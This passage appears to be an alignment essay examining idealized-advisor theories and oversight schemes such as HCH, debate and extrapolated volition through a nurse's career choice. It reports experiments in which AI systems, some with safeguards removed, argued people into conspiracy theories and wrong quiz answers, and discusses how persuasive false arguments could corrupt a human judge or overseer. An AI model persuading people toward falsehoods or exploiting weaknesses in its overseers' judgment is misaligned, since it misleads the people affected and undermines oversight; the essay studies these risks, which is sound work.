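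Brandt can partly answer this, because he counts only information that acts on particular desires. This rules out a treatment that leaves the nurse indifferent to everything, but not one that dulls only her concern for patients.

Velleman objected that the same facts can be presented in many ways that move people differently, so full information would not produce a single reaction. For example, the nurse could learn that one in five graduates makes a living from music by watching a film about the one who does or a film about the four who don't. Both films could be accurate and vivid, yet they would pull her in opposite directions. Showing her both doesn't solve the problem, since her reaction may depend on which she sees last.

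The objection also affects Railton's advisor, who has to be "fully and vividly informed". If the advisor's reaction makes something good for the nurse, her good depends partly on who edits the films. Sobel's defence of idealization helps a little, because he wants the person to get an accurate idea of what each option is like, and a film that makes a rare success look typical doesn't give her one. But his standard gives no reason to prefer one of two equally accurate presentations.

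### A novel and a bliss machine

Joe Carlsmith gives two cases in which a person's values change without any obvious error. In one, a novel that contains no falsehoods or logical mistakes regularly turns its readers into egoists, people who ultimately care only about themselves. An altruist learns that it would convert him too, and has to decide whether his idealized self should read it. He may regard the book as brainwashing, but if he read it, he would think it had shown him a better way to live.

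The other case is a machine that produces bliss. It gives users' brains such a strong reward signal that they come to think time in the machine is the highest good. Travel, good food and love also work through reward signals, so the machine isn't obviously different in kind. Its users may have become addicts, or they may have discovered how good the experience is.

Asking people afterwards whether they approve of the change doesn't help, since the process that changed them also produced their approval. Carlsmith considers another criterion, by which persuasion is suspect if it would have worked whatever its content. If an orator could convince the nurse of anything, she learns nothing about music from his convincing her to study it.

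The criterion catches the orator, but it has three problems:

- It condemns too much. People become attached to whichever town and family they grow up in, and few of them think this makes the attachment suspect.
- It misses the novel, which converts readers because of what it says. A novel with a different message might not convert anyone.
- Its usual justification is that a method which works for any conclusion doesn't track the truth. Someone who gives the verdict a constitutive role can't say this, because the verdict then has nothing to track.

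The third problem doesn't arise for someone who uses the verdict as evidence. They could also apply the criterion in an experiment, by having the same persuader argue for true and false conclusions and seeing whether it succeeds equally often.

### Judgment outside its range

In 2018, Wei Dai described a similar danger in terms borrowed from machine learning. A system trained on one range of cases often fails on cases outside it, a problem researchers call distributional shift. Someone can also search for inputs that the system gets wrong, called adversarial examples. For instance, altering a few pixels in a photograph of a cat can make an image classifier label it as a lorry. Dai argued that human judgment has the same weaknesses because it too developed in a narrow range of situations. He came to think that people may judge sensibly only within a small range of situations whose limits are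 hard to define.

He gave the example of a computer game in which creatures that seem conscious have accidentally evolved. May the player switch it off? Does it help to save the game first if she never means to resume it? What if an identical copy is running elsewhere? Gut feeling is a poor guide to these questions. Leaving the game on isn't a safe default either, because it might waste resources that could do more good.

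The commenter cousin_it trusted gut feeling more than reflection. If someone's grand theory implies that killing a whole class of people will bring a golden age, a gut feeling that this is wrong may be the only thing that stops them. Dai later suggested that instinct and reasoning should check each other, but noted that both can fail in the same direction, as when people reason their way towards what they already want.

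Another researcher thought the comparison with machine learning was weaker than it looks, because explicit reasoning has worked well far outside the conditions in which humans evolved, whereas image classifiers can fail on pictures almost identical to ones they handle correctly. Dai replied that some wrong arguments are probably extremely persuasive. He suggested that cults and conspiracy theories could be examples of people exploiting this weakness in one another, and he doubted that our defences would hold against a much more powerful search for such arguments.

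Searching through more arguments for the most convincing one can make Hugh more likely to hear a false one. Suppose that 1% of the arguments he might hear are false but convince him more than any sound argument could. If he hears one argument at random, the chance that it is one of these is 1%. If a system finds ten arguments at random and gives him the most convincing, the chance is about 10%. With 500 arguments, it is over 99% (1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰). This happens even if the system doesn't intend to deceive him.

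Another commenter asked how a person's values could be wrong about anything if they are the standard. Dai answered that values may behave almost randomly outside their normal region, and that it seems wrong to treat random behaviour as what someone really values. This is plausible, but anyone who gives the verdict a constitutive role then needs a way to tell which of the advisor's reactions express its values and which are noise, and more information won't provide one.

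### One bad argument in three advisors

A nurse feels good when a patient recovers because she wanted the patient to recover. If she cared only about herself, the recovery would give her no pleasure. An old argument for egoism is therefore mistaken. According to that argument, the nurse keeps doing what makes her feel good, so all she has ever wanted is her own satisfaction, and she should choose whichever life gives her more of it.

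Suppose a copy of Hugh near the bottom of an HCH tree is asked, "What does she want from her work?" He thinks of this argument, believes it, and replies, "Her own satisfaction." The copy above him can't see how he reached this answer, so he leaves the patients out of his comparison of the two lives. The Hugh at the top then reads a sensible report on which life would satisfy her more. If the first copy also sends the argument, the copy above can check it, but he has the same blind spots. This can happen without anything as strange as a self-reproducing answer. If each copy has a one in a million chance of convincing himself of something like this, it will happen to about 1,100 copies in cousin_it's tree of 1.1 billion. It will do little harm in most of those cases, but it may do more in a few.

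In a debate, Alice might use the argument to recommend music school. Bob gains by exposing the mistake, which he can do in one sentence. Carlsmith's criterion also gives him a good rebuttal, since the argument would work whatever the nurse did. If she stayed on the ward, Alice could equally say that she only wanted satisfaction.

But Bob wins only if the nurse finds his reply more convincing than the argument. If the argument exploits a weakness in her judgment, she may find his reply unconvincing. Training also rewards both Alice and Bob for finding whatever persuades judges, so Bob may answer a bad argument with a worse one that sounds better.

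An extrapolation can correct this mistake if the system recognises the fallacy and gives the extrapolated nurse that knowledge. It has more trouble with Carlsmith's novel, which contains no mistake to correct. Suppose the system predicts that she would read the novel in the second year of a thirty-year extrapolation and become an egoist. She would then choose her friends and her later reading as an egoist. If the people around her had read it too, there might be nobody to argue with her. After thirty years she would approve of the change. Yudkowsky's measure of distance might not reveal the problem either, because a novel that converts its readers in a weekend makes the result easy to explain.

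### What the defences cost

Designers could limit how much each copy of Hugh reads. A vocabulary of 1,000 words allows only a million two-word messages, so testers could try them all and remove any that make him behave badly. It allows 10⁶⁰ twenty-word messages, which is far too many to test.

With only two words at a time, though, Hugh can check a sum but can't grasp what someone's life is like. The smaller the messages get, the more the tree resembles Yudkowsky's Chinese room, where nobody's kindness affects the outcome. The tree could also work through the argument for egoism in tiny steps that each look harmless. No copy would feel persuaded, but the top Hugh would still receive the conclusion.

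Several people could check each answer in the tree, and any one of them could reject it. If a bad argument independently convinces each of three people 20% of the time, it convinces all three only 0.8% of the time. The three would have to be different people, since copies of Hugh share his blind spots. But this filter would also stop some good arguments that are new or uncomfortable. If each person independently accepts such an argument 70% of the time, all three accept it only 34% of the time.

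An opponent who can reply better protects the judge against arguments with a flaw that someone can state. But the judge then faces two skilled persuaders instead of one. She also needs time for the replies, and refuting a false claim can take much longer than making it.

The deliberator could also put off strange inputs until she is ready for them, as Dai's idealized people can. The nurse could spend some years thinking about egoism and talking to people who had read the novel before reading it herself. But she has to decide when she is ready, and someone afraid of losing her values may never feel ready.

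Dai noticed that this defence best suits people who are certain that their values are right, because they can tell an AI system to block every message that might change those values. People who think they still have something to learn can't do that, and their AI system may also need to ask them about an unfamiliar choice when the question itself could corrupt their judgment. The system may cause this damage if it isn't cautious enough, but if it is very cautious, it may be unable to decide anything.

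### How persuasive AI systems are

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest comparison of AI systems with skilled human persuaders, with four experiments, 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged text messages with a person or an AI system that argued for it, and rated it again. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. The comparison group chatted with an AI system about something non-political.

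| Persuader | Shift towards the proposal, compared with the non-political chat |
|---|---|
| Randomly recruited members of the public | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points |
| AI systems | about 13 points |

The 56 elite debaters included four world champions. They chose the proposals they would argue for, spent about eight paid hours researching, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Later, 43 of them practised against the AI systems that had beaten them and saw what those systems would have written in their place. Their improvement after this coaching could have been due to chance.

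The AI systems' advantage seems to come from how much they write. They averaged 294 words per message and replied in under a second, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took 95 seconds. When the researchers held the systems to roughly the debaters' length and speed, the systems did no better than the coached debaters. Across the groups, the number of checkable factual claims in a conversation predicted its effect very well, and better than the number of accurate claims did. People were also bad at noticing falsehoods. Whether they thought a partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how many of the partner's claims were inaccurate.

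Shorter and slower messages reduced the systems' effect by 4.2 points, which gives some support to limits on reading, though a sizeable effect remained. But people said they had learned less from those messages, so the limit seems to have reduced information along with persuasion.

### Persuasion towards truth and towards falsehood

Nobody can tell whether the people in these experiments ended up with better opinions, because the policy proposals had no right answers. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing Carlsmith's criterion. In this study, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and an AI system then argued either for or against it. An automated fact-check rated 91% of the theories false. The table shows the average change in belief, on a 100-point scale, toward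 the side the system argued for.

| AI system | Arguing against the theory | Arguing for the theory |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | 12.1 | 13.6 |
| Standard GPT-4o | 12.9 | 11.9 |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to use only accurate arguments | 11.0 | 4.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 17.1 | 23.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 25.3 | 16.1 |
| Grok 4 | 18.5 | 20.9 |

Without the instruction to be accurate, GPT-4o was about equally persuasive arguing for or against the theories, so its success was almost no evidence that it was right. The truth did have one advantage in the first experiment, where arguments against a theory changed belief by at least 40 points in 16% of people, compared with 7% for arguments in favour. A fourth newer model, GPT-5.2, mostly argued against the theories despite being instructed to promote them, and belief fell by 14 points.

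Telling GPT-4o to be accurate made its case for the theories about two thirds less persuasive. This was partly because it sometimes refused or argued against the theory, but it was also less persuasive when it complied. The remaining effect came largely from true statements that it chose and arranged to mislead. This partly supports Velleman, since it shows that true statements can lead people toward false beliefs. But GPT-4o often misled people by leaving out context, which full information would restore, whereas Velleman's objection concerns the way complete facts can still move people differently depending on how they are presented.

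In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025), people took a quiz with two possible answers to each question and earned money for being right. A persuader, either another person or the model Claude 3.5 Sonnet, argued for the correct answer on some questions and the wrong one on others.

| Help with the quiz | Correct when the persuader argued for the right answer | Correct when the persuader argued for the wrong answer |
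|---|---|---|
| Human persuader | 78.0% | 62.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.4% | 55.1% |

People who took the quiz alone got 70.2% right. If Claude argued for the right answer half the time, the average would be about 69%, so people would gain nothing from listening to it. Participants became more resistant to Claude's arguments over the ten questions, mainly when it was arguing for a wrong answer. After someone had stayed confident of the right answer while Claude argued against it, they followed Claude on 60.5% of later questions, down from 72.6%. The model dates from 2024, so the effects may differ in size for current systems.

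### What this shows about a judge

Each conversation in these experiments had one persuader and no opponent, so the results show the judge's weaknesses without the protection that debate is supposed to provide. They also show that this protection has to come mostly from the opponent, because a judge who can't tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones as she reads won't filter out the inaccurate ones herself. This fits Carro and colleagues' finding that people judged more accurately after a debate but not after questioning a single consultant.

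Costello and colleagues also provide some indirect evidence about rebuttal. If the two effects in their first experiment added up, someone who heard both sides would end up 1.5 points more inclined to believe the theory. But after the system argued for a theory, the researchers told people that it had misled them, and a second conversation corrected its false claims. Belief fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started. A specific reply seems to do more than cancel the original argument. However, these people had been told which side deceived them, which a debate judge has to work out.

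Limiting both debaters to the same length might also remove the advantage of making more claims, but it wouldn't help if the honest case takes longer to explain. The AI systems in these experiments only had instructions to persuade, whereas debate training would reward them for persuading over many rounds, so they might find stronger methods than any the researchers saw.

Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments are the closest match for the part of the nurse's question that has no answer key. The researchers asked people about the same proposals again five to ten months later. Among those who replied, the AI systems' effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. The nurse's verdict at the end of a debate may therefore differ from the one she would give months later. Developers could wait and ask her again, but a change of mind wouldn't show that the debaters had manipulated her, because people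 also forget good reasons.

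## Checking whether another procedure would give different advice

If the nurse gives one answer after a debate and another six months later, someone has to decide which answer counts. Full information wouldn't remove the difficulty. Sobel's first objection to ideal advisors is that a person's outlook changes over time, so the outlook of her perfectly rational, fully informed self will change too. She therefore has many ideal advisors, one for each moment of her life, and they may disagree.

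crazy88 and a co-author look at the obvious ways out and find a problem with each. A theorist could pick one moment, but it would be arbitrary to consult the nurse as she would be at 52 instead of 53. Combining the advisors' opinions requires a rule for trading them off, which raises the same problems as weighing one person's well-being against another's. And anyone who expects all the advisors to agree has to defend that expectation. The two writers think the objection is just as serious for Personal CEV, because a person's extrapolated wishes will probably vary over time too.

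### A parliament of nurses

Their answer is the parliamentary model, in which some of the nurse's extrapolated selves vote and trade until they have a joint view.

crazy88 and the co-author think this escapes three of Sobel's four objections, the exception being that an advisor might think her better off dead. No member has to go through the amnesia, and voting turns the many voices into one.

But a vote doesn't always produce a single answer. Suppose the parliament consists of the nurse at ages 40, 55 and 70, and has to choose between full training (M), part-time training (P) and staying a nurse (N).

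| Member | Ranking | Her reason |
|---|---|---|
| The nurse at 40 | M > P > N | She wants to play as well as she can |
| The nurse at 55 | P > N > M | She wants some music in her life, but not at the cost of her savings |
| The nurse at 70 | N > M > P | She cares most about her pension, and thinks half a training is a waste of money |

M beats P by two votes to one, P beats N by two to one, and N beats M by two to one. Condorcet described circles like this in 1785. If the parliament votes on two options and then puts the winner against the one left over, the order decides the result:

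- M against P, then the winner against N: the nurse stays at the hospital.
- P against N, then the winner against M: she trains full-time.
- N against M, then the winner against P: she trains part-time.

Trading may not help either. Whichever option the members agree on, two of them would prefer the same alternative and have a reason to reopen the deal.

A points system that gives two points for a first choice and one for a second produces a three-way tie. The members could instead score the options by how much they care, each giving her favourite 10 and her least favourite 0. Suppose that for their second choices, the nurse at 40 gives P 9 points, the nurse at 55 gives N 2, and the nurse at 70 gives M 2. P wins with 19 points, against 12 for each of the others. But if the nurse at 70 cares twice as much as the other two, her scores should count double, and N wins with 22. Nobody has a way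 to measure whether a wish at 70 is twice as strong as a wish at 40.

The choice of members matters as much as the choice of rule. If the nurse at 60 joins and agrees with the nurse at 55, P ties with M and beats N by three votes to one, while N beats M. Part-time training now looks like the obvious compromise. crazy88 and the co-author also warn that picking members at random could produce "a vote by the mad" if most of the lives open to someone would drive her mad.

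The votes don't have to form a circle. The three options lie on a line from no training to full training, and only the nurse at 70 prefers both ends to the middle. If she ranked part-time training (P) above full training, P would beat each of the others by two votes to one. In 2022 the philosopher Horne considered votes among a person's ideal selves and thought, for similar reasons, that such votes might tend to favour moderate options. But Horne doubted that careers can usually be ordered along a single line like this.

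### Who chooses the procedure?

A designer can fix the agenda, the scoring rule and the list of members, but then has to explain why those are the right ones. In 2021, Carlsmith asked more generally what makes one way of idealizing a person the right one. He looked for an answer in the facts, in the person's actual attitudes, and in the attitudes she would have after idealization, and found problems with all three.

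The nurse could know everything about both lives and still be torn between music and security. She would have nothing left to learn, which is why full information seems the best candidate for a procedure that the facts themselves could single out. But the facts would not settle which of the two she should give up, or how much weight she should give a simple principle when it conflicts with a strong intuition. She could borrow the standards that work in physics, where simple theories may be more likely to be true. Carlsmith asks why anyone should use those standards for values if there is no independent truth about values that a simple theory would be more likely to match.

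The nurse could instead use whatever procedure she already favours, but she may favour several. Telling her to choose between them using the best procedure is like telling a group that disagrees about voting rules to settle the disagreement by voting under the best rule. It is also unclear why her attitudes about procedures should overrule her other attitudes. If she wishes she didn't envy her sister, for example, the wish and the envy are both desires, and we need a reason to give the wish priority.

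She may also be wrong about procedures. She might like a method of reflection until she learns that it would make her stop caring about her patients, and then count this against the method. Other people might choose a method that locks in their present beliefs before they have learned anything. If people's actual attitudes determine which procedure is right for them, neither she nor they can be mistaken.

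Asking what she would choose after idealization would account for such mistakes, but this is circular, because we have to know how to idealize her before we can ask. Requiring the idealized nurse to approve of the procedure that produced her doesn't help, since a procedure that made her care only about paperclips would pass.

### One more level of copies

Carlsmith's attempts to specify a perfect procedure also lead to a regress. Suppose what is valuable for him is whatever ten copies of him would want after thinking for a thousand years. The copies can't take any step of reasoning that another ten copies wouldn't endorse after also thinking for a thousand years. He then wonders why the procedure shouldn't use a hundred copies, or a billion years, or another layer of checkers. Wherever he stops, a longer process might have caught a mistake. He compares this to a game of naming the largest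 number.

The same question applies to the depth of an HCH tree, since adding an eleventh level to cousin_it's tree would give it about ten times as much thought. Suppose a tree of depth 2 advises the nurse to go, because she can nearly afford it. At depth 3, a copy of Hugh notices what four years without contributions would do to her pension, and the advice changes to staying. At depth 4, another copy finds a way to keep up the contributions, and the advice changes back to going.

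If the verdict stops changing at some depth, the designer can define Hugh's enlightened judgment as the verdict from that depth onwards. Otherwise, there is no such verdict. Running the tree at a few depths can't show whether the verdict has stopped changing, since three matching verdicts in a row don't guarantee that the next will match. Removing the depth limit doesn't help, because many different systems can then fit the definition of HCH.

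Carlsmith raises the regress as a problem for anyone who wants the procedure to define what is valuable. He doesn't claim that it prevents people from finding a process they would trust more than themselves. The nurse can stop consulting doctors when another opinion isn't worth the fee, and a developer who wants a training target can likewise stop adding levels when another one isn't worth the expense.

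### Hoping for agreement, or doing without it

Perhaps all the procedures would eventually give the same advice. *Against utilitarianism* lists, as a possible reply to Sobel, the claim that the fully informed person at any time would agree with herself at every other time. Carlsmith accepts that such agreement may occur and says it would be convenient. But when a reader asked him, he guessed that where people end up depends a fair amount on where they start.

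A commenter on *Against utilitarianism* suggested a way to rely less on the advisors. If we knew what causes informed people to want what they do, we might be able to look at those causes directly. The commenter's examples include fun, intimacy, knowledge and autonomy. The nurse could then compare how much of each her options offer without simulating anyone. She would still need to decide how to weigh fun against autonomy, which may be what her ideal selves disagree about.

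Another reply is to tolerate some indeterminacy, as we do about what counts as a heap. Carlsmith notes that even if his idealized selves disagree about a lot, few of them are likely to devote their lives to eating bricks. He also thinks it may be right to defer to any of them rather than to his current self. Similarly, the nurse's ideal selves might disagree about M, P and N but agree that she shouldn't resign before the school has offered her a place. Their agreement would protect her from the worst mistakes, but it wouldn't answer her question.

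Carlsmith concludes that at some point people have to choose, because there may be no answer to discover. He applies this even when all the procedures agree. A friend was upset by the thought that his idealized self might turn out to be like Voldemort, the Harry Potter villain. Carlsmith responded that the friend could refuse to follow that self.

### Letting the actual nurse choose

Horne turns a similar idea into a definite rule. If the nurse could survey all her ideal selves, each consistent, fully informed and with a plan for her life, she would choose to be one of them. She should do what that self would want her to do. Horne compares this ideal self to a trustee, who uses their own judgment to look after a person's interests instead of simply carrying out that person's present wishes.

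Horne prefers letting a person choose her own trustee to having her ideal selves vote, because those selves might support the same option for incompatible reasons. If she learned only the result of the vote, she could understand it perfectly and still not be inclined to act on it. Choosing the trustee gives her more of a stake in the advice.

The rule doesn't favour the ideal self most like the actual person, since Horne thinks each ideal self is equally a version of that person. In one of Horne's examples, an environmentalist's ideal selves include a marine biologist, a banker who invests in green technology, and a terrorist who blows up power stations. If the environmentalist looked at the terrorist and suddenly realised that this was what she had always wanted, Horne's rule would favour blowing up power stations, at least as far as the environmentalist's own reasons go.

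It seems odd to let the nurse's actual judgment choose between her ideal selves, since philosophers idealized her because they didn't trust that judgment. Horne replies that none of the ideal selves thinks that bleach is water, so the nurse won't be acting on a factual error whichever one she picks. She is choosing only between lives that the facts permit, and Horne sees no reason why the nurse's own preferences shouldn't decide.

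This reply deals well with factual errors. But Horne acknowledges that the rule works only if the actual person would make a definite choice. If the nurse would pick whichever of the musician and the ward sister she met last, the rule would not settle the choice between them.

### Philosophers and the order of questions

Experiments on moral judgment give some reason to worry that another procedure would give different advice. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, presented pairs of hypothetical cases in different orders to professional philosophers and two comparison groups. *The Instability of Philosophers' Judgments about Hypothetical Moral Scenarios* (Schwitzgebel 2011) gives examples of these pairs, such as a drunk driver who hits a tree and one who hits a girl, or snatching a life vest from a drowning person and failing to offer one. The order affected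 judgments in all three groups by similar amounts, if anything slightly more among the philosophers.

The order of the cases also seemed to affect which principles philosophers accepted. According to the doctrine of the double effect, it is worse to kill someone as a means of saving others than as a side effect of saving them. 62% of philosophers endorsed the doctrine after seeing the cases in one order, compared with 46% after seeing them in the other.

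Schwitzgebel and Cushman, in *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, then looked for conditions that would reduce the effect. They recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Everyone judged two ways of saving five people from a runaway boxcar. In the Switch case, someone diverts it onto a sidetrack, where it kills one person. The other case was either Push, in which someone shoves a hiker in front of the boxcar, or Drop, in which someone pulls a lever that drops a person in front of it. Participants rated each action from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad).

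| Pair of cases | Gave both the same rating when Switch came first | Gave both the same rating when Switch came second |
|---|---|---|
| Switch and Push | 24% | 45% |
| Switch and Drop | 46% | 70% |

Most of the difference came from Switch, which people rated 3.2 on average when they saw it first and 4.2 when they saw it second. Someone who has just condemned pushing a hiker in front of a boxcar may find it harder to approve of diverting the boxcar towards a person.

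Schwitzgebel and Cushman found no sign that reflection reduced the effect of the order in which people saw the cases. They asked half the participants to consider arguments on both sides and other versions of each case, and made them wait 15 seconds before answering. These participants took about twice as long, but the order affected them just as much. The effect was also no smaller among philosophers who said they were experts on these problems or already had a stable opinion. Among professors specialising in ethics, the share who gave both cases the same rating varied from 26% to 56% depending on the order. For the other philosophers it varied from 42% to 52%, though the difference between the groups could have been due to chance.

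Wording mattered even more in another part of the study, where participants chose between a programme with a guaranteed outcome and a gamble with the same expected number of deaths. Among philosophers, 32% chose the gamble when the options stated how many people would be saved, and 79% chose it when they stated how many would die.

But the effect on principles didn't reappear. This time, 59% of philosophers endorsed the doctrine of the double effect after one order and 62% after the other. Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* (2021) reports that later research has confirmed the findings about philosophers' judgments of cases. The evidence that order changes the principles they endorse is weaker.

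An ideal advisor would think for much longer than a minute or two, and the researchers still suspect that the order wouldn't change the leading experts' minds. But Hugh and the judge in a debate are ordinary people with limited time, so they are more like the participants in these experiments than like Railton's advisor.

### Running the deliberation again

Nobody can try every reasonable procedure, but a designer can try several and see whether they agree. For the nurse's question, the designer might vary:

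- the order of the facts, with either the costs or the descriptions of each life coming first;
- the starting day, so that the deliberation begins from the nurse as she is after a week of night shifts, after a holiday, or after a concert;
- the depth, with a standard length and a longer one, which could mean more levels in the tree, more turns in the debate or more years of extrapolation;
- the procedure, which could be HCH with the nurse in Hugh's place, a debate that she judges, or an extrapolation of her wishes.

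Two orders, three days, two depths and three procedures make 36 combinations. Suppose 27 of them tell her to go to music school and nine tell her to stay. A 75% majority sounds fairly solid, but two runs picked at random would agree only 61% of the time, compared with 49% if the runs had split evenly. It is more useful to look at where the disagreement comes from:

| Starting day | Go | Stay |
|---|---|---|
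| After a week of night shifts | 12 | 0 |
| After a holiday | 3 | 9 |
| After a concert | 12 | 0 |

In this invented example, the answer depends heavily on the starting day and hardly at all on the order, depth or procedure. The nurse wants to leave when she is exhausted or has music in her head, and usually wants to stay when she is rested. The system shouldn't act on the majority verdict, but it could tell her what the answer depends on and suggest something she can easily undo, such as three months of day shifts and an evening class, before she asks again.

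The designer should also repeat some runs without changing anything. The judges in Ought's experiment often disagreed about the same step of an argument, so some disagreement may be noise rather than an effect of the order or the day. The designer should choose the variations before seeing any results, to avoid dropping those that give an unwelcome answer. How much disagreement is acceptable depends on how the advice will be used. A system that will act once for all of humanity needs far more agreement than one whose advice the nurse can ignore.

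A few matching runs can be misleading. If one combination in five would reverse the verdict, ten combinations picked at random would all still give the same verdict about 11% of the time. With 36 combinations, the chance falls below 0.1%, if they are drawn from a much larger set.

Even if every run agreed completely, the verdict could still be wrong, because all the runs may rely on the same unrepresentative musicians or share the same blind spots. Carlsmith imagines a worse case, in which the same idea corrupts every version of him on the way to full information, whatever route he takes. His idealized selves would then agree completely because of that corruption.

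Runs can also agree because they ignore the facts. A procedure that always tells people to keep their jobs would pass this test perfectly. The designer can check for this by changing a fact that should affect the advice. If all 36 runs tell the nurse to go, and still do when the designer adds that the school will close within a year, their agreement gives very little reason to trust the advice.
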